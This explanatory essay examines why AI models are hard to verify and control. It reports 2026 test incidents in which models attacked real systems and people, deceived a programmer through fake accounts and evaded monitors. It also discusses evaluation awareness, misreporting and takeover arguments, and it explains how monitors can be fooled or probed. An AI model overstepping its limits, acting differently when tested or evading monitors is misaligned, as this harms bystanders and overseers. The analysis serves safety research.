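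A trained model is hard to verify because it contains no readable rule that covers untested inputs, rather than because it has so many possible inputs. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3 × 10^38 possible inputs, but engineers trust it after testing very few of them because they can read the rule for addition in the code. Without such a rule, a model's correct answer to one request is weaker evidence that it will answer the next one correctly.

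Developers do publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave. In the constitution for its Claude models, Anthropic asks them to behave the same whether or not they seem to be under test. This request is more like the residents' wish for a comfortable shower than the requirement that the water stay within 2 degrees of the chosen temperature. Testers can judge individual cases against it, but they may disagree.

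Developers can also set strict limits, but only on dangers someone has thought of. Before a July 2026 test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, did not tell the models to avoid manipulating people. In a statement quoted by Cyber Daily, AISI later said it had not been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

### The test incidents of 2026

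In the summer of 2026, AISI and Anthropic each discovered that models had acted against real people or companies during cybersecurity tests. In these tests, a model had to break into a fictional network and find a hidden piece of data. To measure what the models could do, the testers had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking.

Anthropic found four incidents, involving seven runs and four models, in exercises built by an outside partner. The instructions said the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left a connection open. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside computers installed it. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security firms that examine new code in isolation. Mythos 5 then got into one firm's live database.

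AISI had deliberately given its models internet access. In its technical report, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes, AISI counted 19 instances of unapproved action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two exercises. Mythos 5 accounted for nine of them, in 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted harmful code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the stranger to accept it. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm.

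| Model | What the setup contributed | What the model contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic's test) | A false statement that there was no internet access | Explained away evidence that the systems were real |
| Internal research model | The same false statement | Concluded that it was using a replica of the internet, but stopped when it found otherwise |
| Opus 4.7 | A fictional target with a name like a real company's | Recognised the company as real but did not check that it had permission |
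| Early version of Opus 4.6 | A command for abandoning the task that did not work | Treated outside systems as part of the exercise |
| Mythos 5 (AISI's test) | Open internet access and a task with no apparent solution | Targeted a person who had nothing to do with the exercise |

The harm depended on the connection in every case, since no model can attack an outside computer from a properly isolated network. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) therefore argues that test environments must prevent harm however the models behave. The exercises also pushed models towards outside systems, because a model that respects the limits can only fail a task that has no permitted solution.

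When Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* in July 2026, it blamed the incidents mostly on the setup. It considered them closer to operational failures because the models' written reasoning described the targets as simulated. In September, Anthropic said it should not have drawn such a strong conclusion about the models' beliefs from their written reasoning. By then it had run experiments to separate the model's contribution from the setup's.

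In these replays, researchers cut the record of a run off just before an important step, edited it, and let a model continue with simulated responses. In one experiment, they showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the original run on its own. The copies correctly judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system, but during the run, the model had clearly done so in its reasoning in only three cases, about 1%.

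The researchers then added stronger evidence that the systems were real, just before Mythos 5 settled on its plan. The share of replays in which it reasoned that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went ahead about 45% of the time, as before. It dropped the original route in every replay only when a line stated outright that the computer was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of replays.

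Replaying the same point in the run with only the model changed gives a more direct comparison. Mythos 5 held back from the next step in about 23% of replays, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. But Opus 5 almost never held back when researchers replayed a decision from the internal research model's run.

These results support controlling both the model and its surroundings. An isolated network would have contained even the worst model, and a better model would usually have done no harm on the faulty network. Suppose 1 in 100 exercises has an unnoticed internet connection, and a model attacks outsiders in 60% of those. An attack then occurs in 6 of every 1,000 exercises. Making unnoticed connections ten times rarer would cut this to 6 in 10,000, and using a model that attacks only 1% of the time would cut it to 1 in 10,000. Doing both would cut it to 1 in 100,000.

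Isolation is also easier in a test than in ordinary work. A company that wants an agent to book flights or answer customers has to connect it to the outside world, and so relies more on the model's own behaviour.

### When test results do not carry over

Boeing's simulator sessions left out the alarms that pilots would face, which a better simulation would have included. With AI models, even small differences between a test and real use can matter.

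One such difference is between asking a model about an action and giving it a task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed AISI's worst run after adding up to 16 statements to the model's summary of its earlier work. The statements indicated that the targeted person was real and had no part in the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 usually said with about four statements added that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the exercise. With all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

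A questionnaire would therefore have given a badly misleading picture of Mythos 5. Five of the other six models tested also frequently continued attacks that they said would harm real people. The size of the gap between the models' answers and their behavior depended on how the question was worded. When they were asked simply whether the person was real, only Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 showed a clear gap.

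The length of a task matters too. Anthropic found that a reminder to stay within the exercise stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays if it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% if it came three steps earlier. The original run had 1,881 actions. A short test that begins with the rules could overstate how well a model would follow them hours into a real job.

Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed misbehaviour this severe. They had never included a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic has since added one, but the next accident may involve another combination of conditions that nobody has tested.

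Two tests of similar behaviour can also give very different results. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, Opus 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 31% of runs. In simulated exercises by Järviniemi and colleagues, it tried to deliver harmful code in 1% of runs. Anthropic counted more kinds of action and used an automated tester that tried to provoke them, which probably explains much of the difference. Neither figure measures how often the model would misbehave in a company's own offices.

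### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a pump, which works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, a model may behave differently during a test. Its output depends on its input, and a test often contains clues that it is a test.

The clues can distort the results in either direction. If they suggest that the outside world is simulated, a model may act more recklessly than it would in real use, since no one could get hurt. In 89% of its runs in AISI's simulated exercises, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the responses it received were fabricated, so its attack rate there may be higher than it would be in real use. AISI still advises testers to take such misbehaviour seriously, because Mythos 5 also described real people as simulated.

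If the clues instead suggest that someone is testing the model's conduct, it may act more carefully than usual. This possibility appeared in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2% of runs, but much more often in the reasoning of later Claude models, which also attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better behaviour and how much from better recognition of tests.

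Anthropic tries to measure this recognition from a model's internal activity. In its audits of Mythos 5.2, the activity suggested that awareness of a test had shaped a choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Opus 5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in the post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how the awareness changes the model's behavior.

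The more often a model recognises tests, the more its test results can understate its misbehaviour. As a rough calculation, suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, which happens in a share *a* of tests, and the tests are otherwise alike. If it misbehaves in a share *m* of all tests, it misbehaves in *m*/(1 − *a*) of the tests it does not recognise. The measured rate is too low by a factor of about 1.8 when *a* is 43%, which a developer could allow for, but by a factor of 100 when *a* is 99%.

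A score of zero is harder to correct. Opus 5.5 did not try to deliver harmful code in any of 300 AISI runs. If the runs are independent, the true rate in such exercises is probably below 1%. But if the model had recognised 270 of them as tests and behaved well for that reason, only the other 30 would be informative, and 30 runs are too few to rule out a rate of nearly 10%.

### A new version as a new part

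Models with similar names can behave very differently. The table lists each developer's models roughly in order of release and shows how often each model tried to deliver harmful code to an outsider in AISI's simulated exercises.

| Developer | Model | Runs with an attempt | Main reason for holding back, according to its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
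| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or not allowed |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or not allowed |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or not allowed |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or not allowed |

The rate fell by a factor of 200 between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1, but rose more than fourfold between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra. A company therefore cannot assume that an update will be safer or that earlier test results still apply. The reason a model holds back also matters. GPT-5.5 got a perfect score mostly because it ran into obstacles that a more capable successor might overcome. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why the rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to its successors.

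Developers can cause such a change without meaning to. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5. One was trained partly on tasks that it could not legitimately complete, where it was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic worried that these tasks made the model lazy, and left them out of the other version's training. The version trained without them did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the usual variation between training runs. Staff found that version much more useful, so Anthropic released it.

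Anthropic now considers this a mistake. In a later experiment, it took a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 and finished the training with more tasks of this kind. On a scale from 1 to 10, where 10 is the worst, the new copy averaged 2.8 for reasoning its way around inconvenient evidence, compared with 4.1 for the released model. In ordinary software, an engineer can often trace which other parts use the altered code, but Anthropic had to train the model both ways to learn what the change did. Its tests at the time were not sensitive enough to detect the problem.

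Tests can still be good enough to stop a release. In September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model*). OpenAI had been expected to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex the following month. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). One tested whether the model stayed within its permissions, and the other tested whether it accurately reported what it had done.

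This is a good argument for testing the model as well as its surroundings. Thousands of customers might have connected GPT-6.1 Astra to their own systems, and few of them could have run these tests or built a safeguard for every weakness. OpenAI could protect all of them with one decision. A bad result is also more informative than a good one, because a model that recognises a test can adjust its behaviour to pass.

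When a specification is missing, testers can instead compare a model with its predecessor, which is practical because they only have to decide which of the two behaved better. However, this sets a low standard if the predecessor behaved badly, and GPT-6 Astra had tried to attack outsiders in about a third of AISI's runs. A series of small declines could also go unnoticed if each fell within the normal variation between tests, as the decline in Mythos 5 did. Developers can guard against this by also setting a fixed limit.

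### What makes models different from human operators

Employers can't specify in advance what a person will do in every situation either. Airports manage this risk with air traffic controllers by selecting, training, licensing and supervising them, and by limiting what each can do alone. The lack of a specification is therefore not enough to rule out using a model. Many of the same precautions make sense for models, but some are less effective because models differ from people.

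Unlike a person, a model can be run as thousands of copies that share the same tendencies. All four runs in the Opus 4.7 incident attacked the same real company. Copies don't always act alike, as Mythos 5's nine unapproved runs out of 43 show. But suppose 1% of people would take a certain dangerous shortcut. A firm with 1,000 employees should expect about ten to take it. If there is instead a 1% chance that a model has this habit, a firm running 1,000 copies has a 99% chance that none will take the shortcut and a 1% chance that all of them will. The expected number is ten in both cases, but the firm is much less likely to survive 1,000 shortcuts than ten.

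Copies also make investigation easier. No one can return a pilot to the same moment in a flight 25 times, with no memory of earlier attempts, and change one instrument reading each time, but researchers did almost exactly this with Mythos 5. A developer that corrects a fault can also replace every copy, whereas an airline has to retrain its pilots one by one.

Models also work fast and without breaks. The runs in Anthropic's incidents involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, during which Mythos 5 took an action every 20 to 65 seconds on average. A person could keep up that pace for a while but would eventually stop to sleep, and a colleague might ask what they were doing.

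The most important difference may be experience. A controller with ten years of service has a record that will still be relevant next year. Supervisors also know a lot about people in general, including that they get tired and that most hesitate to hurt a stranger. Someone who explains clearly why an attack would be wrong is usually less likely to carry it out, but Mythos 5 gave such explanations and attacked anyway. Anthropic deployed Mythos 5 in June 2026 and had reached Mythos 5.2 by mid-November, so no version built a long record before the next one came out.

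### Checks, proofs and a look inside

One response to these problems is to treat the model as an untrusted part and surround it with checks, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Anthropic tested its existing safeguards against the three incidents it studied in depth and found that the filters that block hacking in its public products would have stopped all three. But these filters flag so much of a legitimate hacking exercise that testers do not use them there, which leaves some of the most dangerous work without this safeguard.

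Another safeguard, which reviews an agent's actions before they take effect, would have blocked 66% of Mythos 5's actions and 55% of Opus 4.7's. It would have blocked only 7% of the internal research model's, perhaps because that run looked much like an ordinary exercise. The difficulty of specifying the model has partly become a difficulty of specifying the safeguard, since someone has to define how permitted hacking differs from an attack.

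A third safeguard, a monitor that reads the records afterwards, would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about 50%. With the internal research model, however, the monitor noticed the harm only because the model had described it in its reasoning. A company would therefore do better to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning than to choose one.

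Formal verification offers more certainty by proving mathematically that a program has a stated property for every possible input. For example, if a tiny network takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and produces 2*x* + 1, we can prove that its output never exceeds 3 without running a single test. A frontier model involves vastly more arithmetic, but the deeper problem is deciding what to prove. We can't write "the model never harms a bystander" as a formula, because nobody knows how to define a bystander in terms of the numbers inside the network.

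Proofs are more useful for the ordinary software around a model. An engineer could prove that a program never opens a shower valve when the water is above 45 degrees, whatever the model requests. The proof would still depend on the thermometer being accurate and on the landlord installing the program correctly. Anthropic intended its test environments to be isolated from the internet, but the installed version differed from the intended design, so a proof that the design was isolated would not have helped.

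The remaining reply is to understand the model's internals well enough to predict what it will do. If researchers could read the rules that training produced, they could check a model much as they check ordinary code. Anthropic used two tools for reading internals to investigate the Mythos 5 incident. One translates internal activity into a paragraph of English, and the other measures how closely the activity resembles what usually comes before a particular word. The results weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes more confident than its internal state. Anthropic warns that the translations can include invented details, and it relied more on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions.

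Both tools describe the model's activity at particular moments in a run, and neither produces a readable set of rules, so engineers cannot use them to predict what the model will do in a situation they have not tried. Anthropic finds even these descriptions hard to interpret with confidence, though it regards them as meaningful evidence when both tools point to similar ideas.

Such tools could still be a useful additional safeguard. When the written reasoning is misleading, a monitor that reads internal activity might catch a problem that a monitor reading the text would miss, provided the two make different mistakes. Developers can check this by running both on the same known incidents and counting how many both miss.

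## A component that responds to its controls

A monitor that missed 5% of past incidents will probably miss about 5% of future ones of the same kind. That assumption is reasonable for pumps and for most human mistakes, but poor for anything that can learn how the monitor works and change its behaviour in response.

### A lock, a habit and a burglar

A stranger might get through the front door of a block of flats for three reasons. The lock might jam open, which is a random failure. Residents might prop the door open for a party, which is ordinary variation. Or a burglar might study the door and find a way in, which is adaptation, meaning behaviour that changes in response to the safeguard.

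Suppose the lock jams open on 1 night in 1,000 and residents prop the door open on 1 night in 50. Someone who tries the door on a random night will find it open about 2.1% of the time. That figure is correct as an average over all nights, but it doesn't apply to a burglar who has watched the building. The burglar will wait until there is music on the stairs, and will find the door open almost every time.

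Adaptation also changes how much a safeguard is worth. Suppose burglars try the front door on 80% of visits and get in half the time. On the other 20%, they try the back door and get in 40% of the time. Overall, they get in on 48% of visits. The landlord can afford either a much better front lock, which would cut the success rate at that door to 5%, or modest improvements to both doors, which would cut the rate at each to 20%.

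| | Burglars keep their habits | Burglars choose the weaker door |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 48% | 50% |
| Better front lock | 12% | 40% |
| Both doors improved | 20% | 20% |

A landlord who expects burglars to respond to a new front lock will improve both doors, whereas one who relies on the burglars' past visits will buy only the front lock. The first landlord chooses the defence *d* that minimises the largest loss *L* that any attack *a* could cause, or min over *d* of max over *a* of *L*(*d*, *a*). An ordinary risk assessment instead averages the loss over attacks, using probabilities that stay fixed whatever the defence.

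The US Department of Homeland Security used fixed probabilities in its 2006 assessment of biological terrorism. For each of 18 stages, experts estimated how likely the terrorists or the government were to choose each option. The estimated probability of a terrorist's choice did not depend on how much damage the attack would do. Critics objected that terrorists would notice any large investment in defence and plan around it.

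An AI model can adapt to its controls without malice or even a plan. An agent that finds one route blocked may try another to finish its task. In Anthropic's replays, for example, some copies of Mythos 5 dropped an attack and then looked for a simulated way to carry it out.

Training can also make a model adapt to its controls. Suppose a model cheats on 100 practice tasks and a monitor catches 90 of them. Training then discourages those 90 cheats and rewards the other 10. If the 10 have something in common, such as spreading the cheat across several files, the model will cheat that way more often, and the monitor's 90% success rate will fall. A model might also work out what the monitor looks for and deliberately avoid it, which worries safety researchers most.

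### Where the methods stop

Some people who apply systems methods to AI acknowledge this limit. Carlucci and colleagues explain that FRAM assumes variation comes from people and systems "doing their best under imperfect conditions". An analyst who used it on the block of flats would probably find the propped door but not the burglar. None of the ways they expect an AI developer's controls to weaken requires an agent to act strategically. They also rejected HAZOP, a method from the chemical industry that looks for departures from a design's intended conditions, such as too much flow in a pipe. One reason was that it isn't suited to dealing with opponents.

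STPA can go further because its analysts assume the worst case and can ask what happens if a command fails for any reason. Barrett and colleagues include a scenario in which an AI system obeys the command to stop only when stopping does not interfere with its own goals. They also relay a distinction between passive loss of control, in which people stop supervising an AI system properly, and active loss of control, in which the system undermines their supervision.

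However, their analysis doesn't cover people who deliberately subvert controls, or AI agents in separate systems that collude with each other. They say it is an open question whether their framework applies to artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at most tasks) or superintelligence (AI that far exceeds them), and that there can be no evidence about this yet. A more immediate problem is that any such analysis includes only the scenarios its analysts imagine. A list that covers 95% of the risk is very good against random failure, but an opponent may target the other 5%.

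### Acting on the controllers

In Leveson's hierarchy of controllers, a faulty train door can send the guard a false reading, but it can't change the guard's training or the regulator's budget. Some safety researchers argue that AI is different because a capable agent could act on any level of the hierarchy that controls it, from the logs of its own activity up to the law. It might do so because someone told it to, or because it acquired a goal nobody intended.

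Every controller has to observe, understand, decide and act, and an AI system could interfere with each step. False logs would stop a company from seeing what its agent had done. A copy of the agent running on computers the company did not know about would send no logs and receive no commands. Lobbying could distort a regulator's understanding of the danger or its decision. If people came to depend on AI for their income, they might understand the danger and still be unable to act.

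Interference at one level could make it easier to interfere at the next. An agent with a falsely clean record might receive wider permissions and could use them to alter the tests for its successor, which managers and regulators would then rely on. Oversight could also weaken without any misconduct by the AI. As agents take over research, fewer employees see what is going on, so fewer can object or warn a regulator.

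Researchers have observed parts of this and predicted the rest.

| Controller | What an AI system could act on | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Monitors | Reports of its own work | Observed in tests: GPT-6.1 Astra did worse than its predecessor at reporting what it had done |
| Human reviewers | Their judgement | Observed once, against an outsider: Mythos 5 created fake accounts to press a programmer to accept its code |
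| Evaluators | Its own conduct during tests | Observed: awareness of a test appeared to affect some of Mythos 5.2's choices |
| Company managers | The research and advice they rely on | Predicted |
| Regulators, courts and voters | Lobbying, legal action and propaganda | Predicted |

The observed cases are weaker than they may look. An inaccurate report can be a mistake, and the programmer whom Mythos 5 targeted had no authority over it. To influence a legislature, a model would need wide access and a consistent aim over a long time, and none of these cases shows both. But they do show that a model's behaviour can affect the feedback its controllers receive from it, which is enough to undermine a safety analysis that treats this feedback as an instrument reading.

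*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many properties that make frontier models possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than the institute had anticipated. This finding is about how likely a monitor is to catch a misbehaving model, and does not show that models are trying to escape notice more often.

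### What security engineers already do

A good reply is that other professions have long dealt with intelligent opponents. While safety engineers mostly try to prevent accidents, security engineers try to prevent deliberate harm, and they can do so without assigning probabilities to what an attacker will do. They design a lock assuming the burglar knows exactly how it works, so that its security depends only on the key.

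Fraud control works in a similar way. A bank can guard against fraud without predicting who will steal. It may bar the employee who adds a supplier from also approving payments to it. Some banks make staff take two weeks' leave at a time, because many frauds come to light when the person hiding them is away.

STPA also has a security version, STPA-Sec. According to *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems* (2026), Young and Leveson proposed it because they regarded security as another property of the whole system. Analysts follow the usual steps and consider deliberate acts only in the last one, when they ask what could cause each unsafe command.

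On Thomas's train, for example, the controller might close the doors on a passenger because the doorway sensor had broken or because someone had taped over it. In both cases, the doors must not close without a valid reading, so starting from the loss is a sensible way to handle safety and security together. But the remedies can differ, because a second sensor of the same kind protects well against a random breakdown but poorly against someone who can tape over both.

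*An STPA-based Approach for Systematic Security Analysis* (2020) reports that STPA-Sec gave no guidance on how to identify security causes, which a later version, STPA-SafeSec, tried to provide. The same paper cites a comparison on self-driving cars in which STPA-Sec was strong on people and organisations while another method, CHASSIS, focused more on what an attacker might do, and an analyst worried about an adaptive model needs both.

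Safety and security can also conflict. A fire door should unlock when the alarm sounds, so a burglar could set off the alarm to get in. The aircraft carriers' rule that anyone can stop the work has the same weakness, because someone could use it to do harm. If a company uses one agent to monitor another, an off switch that everyone can reach could also turn off the monitor. *Bridging Safety and Security* notes that researchers have combined STPA with a US government framework for security risks to detect such conflicts automatically.

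### Models as insiders

In October 2026, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, proposed that companies treat AI models as insider risks, the term for employees and others whose legitimate access lets them do damage. Nadella (2026), in *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, says models are not necessarily malicious, but any capable actor with access to important systems can make mistakes or be compromised. He says companies should "separate the supply of intelligence from the authority over it".

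An agent that pays suppliers would then have its own identity, as an employee does, and access only to what it needs for payments. The controls on its access would sit outside the model, where the agent could not alter them. It would leave a record that people could read and nobody could tamper with, and an authorised person could stop it mid-task. The company would test the whole system continuously, including how it copes with attacks, and would tell the people affected if something went wrong.

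Nadella sets aside what he calls the hard problem of alignment and starts with containment. This is close to Bloomfield and Rushby's position, although he does not ask developers to give up on alignment. His essay reports no tests of the approach, and Microsoft, which sells AI and security software, would benefit if other companies agreed with him. Even so, the advice is sound as a minimum, since it would be odd to give an agent more freedom than a new employee in the accounts department.

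Some precautions against insiders should work even better on models. A company can record everything an agent does on its systems, which few employees would tolerate. Other precautions depend on things that models lack, such as the salary, reputation and possibly liberty that an employee risks by stealing. Requiring two weeks' leave, so that a replacement can notice wrongdoing, reveals little if the replacement is another copy with the same habits. The company would have to bring in a different model or a person.

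Approval by two people also loses much of its value when copies of one model replace them. If 1% of employees would join in a fraud, a random pair would both be willing only 1 time in 10,000, but two copies of one model could both be willing close to 1 time in 100. A colleague who notices something odd and reports it is another safeguard that a company could lose without realising it.

### Defenders of comparable ability

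These fields have mostly dealt with opponents who are about as capable as the defenders. An auditor knows as much accounting as the clerk falsifying the books, and a locksmith can try the burglar's methods on a new lock. If an AI system became much better than its guards at finding weaknesses, the guards might not think of the ones it would exploit.

Barrett and colleagues offer a partial answer. They note that analysts have already applied STPA to cases where a weaker intelligence controls a stronger one, such as a chief executive running an organisation of thousands of people. They acknowledge that AI may differ from people in its speed, in how hard it pushes towards a goal, and in how widely it could deceive. The comparison is also weak because thousands of copies of one model might not compete, complain or report each other as employees do. Employees have different interests, and this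 behaviour gives chief executives a lot of help in keeping control.

A defender's position can make up for a lack of ability. Prison guards can hold prisoners cleverer than they are, because the guards control the doors. A developer can choose what a model sees, cut off its access, and replay its decisions, which are advantages no bank has over a burglar. A £5,000 daily limit in the bank's own software restrains a brilliant agent as well as a stupid one, as long as the agent can't access the software or persuade a manager to raise the limit.

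The right answer therefore depends on what the agent is connected to. A large gap in ability may not matter much if the agent can only propose payments below a fixed limit. But a company that lets the agent write its software, advise its managers and help design its security has given away most of the advantage of position. Both answers are still predictions for systems far more capable than their guards, because no one has tested either on such a system.

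### Safeguards with the same blind spots

The obvious way to find more capable guards is to use AI. Taylor and colleagues say that language models now commonly review an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both. This helps with speed and some gaps in ability, but the guard may have the same weaknesses as the model it reviews.

Nadella recommends that models test and verify each other, but warns that this can create "nested black boxes", with one opaque model checking another. He therefore says that no model should verify its own work and no important outcome should depend on a single model. Using a second model from a different company may not be enough. Developers train their models on much of the same public text with similar methods, so an argument that misleads one model could mislead the other. Nadella gives no figures for how often this happens.

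A related weakness has already appeared in the Anthropic monitor that Mythos 5's reasoning misled. In that case, Mythos 5 had made a persuasive error but had not adapted to the monitor.

The build-up of agent-written code and tests that Carlucci and colleagues warn about could also give a model and its safeguards the same faults. If a coding agent has a consistent bias, such as ignoring a certain kind of error, the bias can gradually enter the tests that should detect it. This could happen even if the agent and the monitor were different models, although this is only a prediction.

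As with safeguards against floods and power cuts, several monitors give less protection if they share a weakness. The problem is worse if the agent adapts to the monitors. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions, including 2% that both miss. An agent that ignored the monitors would get 2% of its harmful actions past them, but one that had learned which actions both miss could get nearly all of them through.

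It might learn this by trial and error. If the company only blocked each action it caught and let the agent continue, even an agent choosing at random would have more than a 50% chance of getting something through within 35 attempts. Suspending the agent the first time a monitor catches it would prevent most of those attempts. The company can also avoid telling the agent why an action was blocked or training the model on the monitor's verdicts. Ordinary software, such as the bank's payment limit, is useful alongside the AI monitors because arguments can't change what it allows.

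## Whether oversight can keep up with capability

A payment limit has only one response, which is to refuse, but it still stops an agent that has thought of many reasons to spend more. Ashby's law of requisite variety seems to rule this out, and some people cite the law as proof that humans can't control an AI more capable than themselves.

### Ten disturbances and four responses

Suppose a heater corrects the temperature of the water supplied to a shower. The water arrives too cold by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 9, so there are ten possible disturbances. The heater has four settings, which add 0, 3, 6 or 9 degrees. The table shows how far the water ends up from the target temperature, with the best result for each disturbance in bold.

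| Supply too cold by | Add 0 | Add 3 | Add 6 | Add 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **0** | +3 | +6 | +9 |
| 1 | **−1** | +2 | +5 | +8 |
| 2 | −2 | **+1** | +4 | +7 |
| 3 | −3 | **0** | +3 | +6 |
| 4 | −4 | **−1** | +2 | +5 |
| 5 | −5 | −2 | **+1** | +4 |
| 6 | −6 | −3 | **0** | +3 |
| 7 | −7 | −4 | **−1** | +2 |
| 8 | −8 | −5 | −2 | **+1** |
| 9 | −9 | −6 | −3 | **0** |

Three outcomes remain (−1, 0 and +1), and no other choice of settings could reduce them to two. Each setting gives a different result for every disturbance, so an outcome can appear at most once in each of the four columns. Two outcomes could therefore cover at most eight of the ten rows.

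In general, *D* disturbances and *R* responses leave at least *D*/*R* outcomes, provided no response gives the same result for two disturbances. Here 10/4 is 2.5, so at least three outcomes remain. Taking logarithms turns the division into a subtraction, and the law becomes V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses), where *V* is the logarithm of the number of each.

*The Law of Requisite Variety*, a page on the Principia Cybernetica website, also subtracts a term *K* for buffering, which absorbs disturbances without any action by the controller. If a storage tank evened out the supply so that only five temperatures reached the heater, the minimum number of outcomes would fall from three to two. The page also gives the example of a bacterium with only two actions, increasing or decreasing its random movements. It copes with a complex environment because random movement usually takes it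 somewhere favourable.

### What a good regulator has to know

A controller also has to choose the right response, and *The Law of Requisite Knowledge* points out that this gets harder as the number of responses grows. Roger Conant and Ashby made a stronger claim in 1970: "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system."

Conant and Ashby's theorem proves less than this. It concerns a regulator that picks a response to each state of a system, and it defines a good regulator as one that makes outcomes as predictable as possible. If a regulator sometimes gives one response to a state and sometimes another, always giving one of the two would be simpler and make outcomes at least as predictable. The simplest of the best regulators therefore gives one fixed response to each state, and they call this matching of responses to states a model.

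By that definition, a card listing the best heater setting for each supply temperature is a model, although it contains nothing about why the water is cold or how cold it will be tomorrow. A regulator that always does the same thing also qualifies, if that is the best response in every state. The theorem covers only the best possible regulators, and oversight can be good enough without meeting that standard. It therefore does not prove that overseers need to understand how an AI system works inside.

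### Whether the law rules out control

The argument that people could not control a more capable AI combines the two ideas. The AI could do more things than its overseers have responses for, and they could not model something they don't understand. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, give a milder warning that people might be unable to control an AI "vastly beyond our understanding", even if its developers had aligned it perfectly (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*).

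The law, however, concerns only outcomes that someone cares about. If a resident is comfortable within 2 degrees of the target, a heater with two settings is enough. It can add 2 degrees when the supply is up to 4 degrees too cold, and 7 degrees when the supply is colder than that. Each setting gives the same result, a comfortable shower, for five different disturbances, so the condition behind the law no longer holds. A payment limit works the same way, because a refusal has the same result whatever the agent was trying to buy.

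Overseers can also reduce the variety they have to match by limiting what an agent can do. An agent that can use any of ten tools at each of five steps has 100,000 possible sequences, and restricting it to three tools reduces that number to 243.

Overseers do not always need to understand the AI's choices. A mediocre chess player can referee a world champion's game, because checking that a move is legal takes much less skill than finding a good one. But the same referee could not tell whether the champion was losing on purpose.

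Restricting what an AI can do stops working when the AI needs wide powers to be useful. Suppose a hospital uses an AI agent to defend its network. To stop an intruder within seconds, the agent must be able to disconnect machines, cancel passwords and lock out staff, and any of these could shut down the hospital if the agent used it wrongly. Requiring a person to approve each step would guard against this, but it would make the agent too slow to stop the intruder.

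Restriction also fails when the harm comes through what people want from the AI. An agent that can only print designs for new drugs has almost no powers, but if no chemist can judge the designs, the hospital has to run slow trials, trust the agent or do without the drugs. The temptation to trust it grows with its abilities, because restricting a more capable agent gives up more useful work, and a competitor may not restrict its own.

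Ashby's law cannot prove that controlling advanced AI is impossible, because nobody has counted the disturbances a frontier model could cause or the responses available to a government. Berrisford (2019), in *Ashby's law of requisite variety*, calls attempts to apply the law to human institutions "more art than science", and the same is true of applying it to AI. Designers can still use the law to ask whether an agent's permissions are growing faster than its overseers' ability to respond.

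### Learning from failure

Ashby's law also doesn't account for the time it takes to find the right response. People often find it only after an accident, and commercial aviation became safe partly by learning from crashes. In 1954, two Comets, the first type of jet airliner, broke up in flight within three months. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the pressure inside until the metal cracked from fatigue. Manufacturers designed later aircraft to resist such fatigue.

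Learning from a crash works only if investigators can recover the evidence and someone can ground the remaining aircraft before the fault causes another crash. Even in aviation, this sometimes takes too long, as when a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that people could not learn about superintelligence in this way. When an AI is too weak to overpower humanity, its developers can survive a failure, correct their methods and try again, but the first serious failure of a strong enough AI may leave nobody to make the correction. The methods therefore have to work the first time on a strong AI, although developers can test them only on weaker ones. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can't retrieve for repairs, though NASA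 could study the loss of its two Mars spacecraft and build others.

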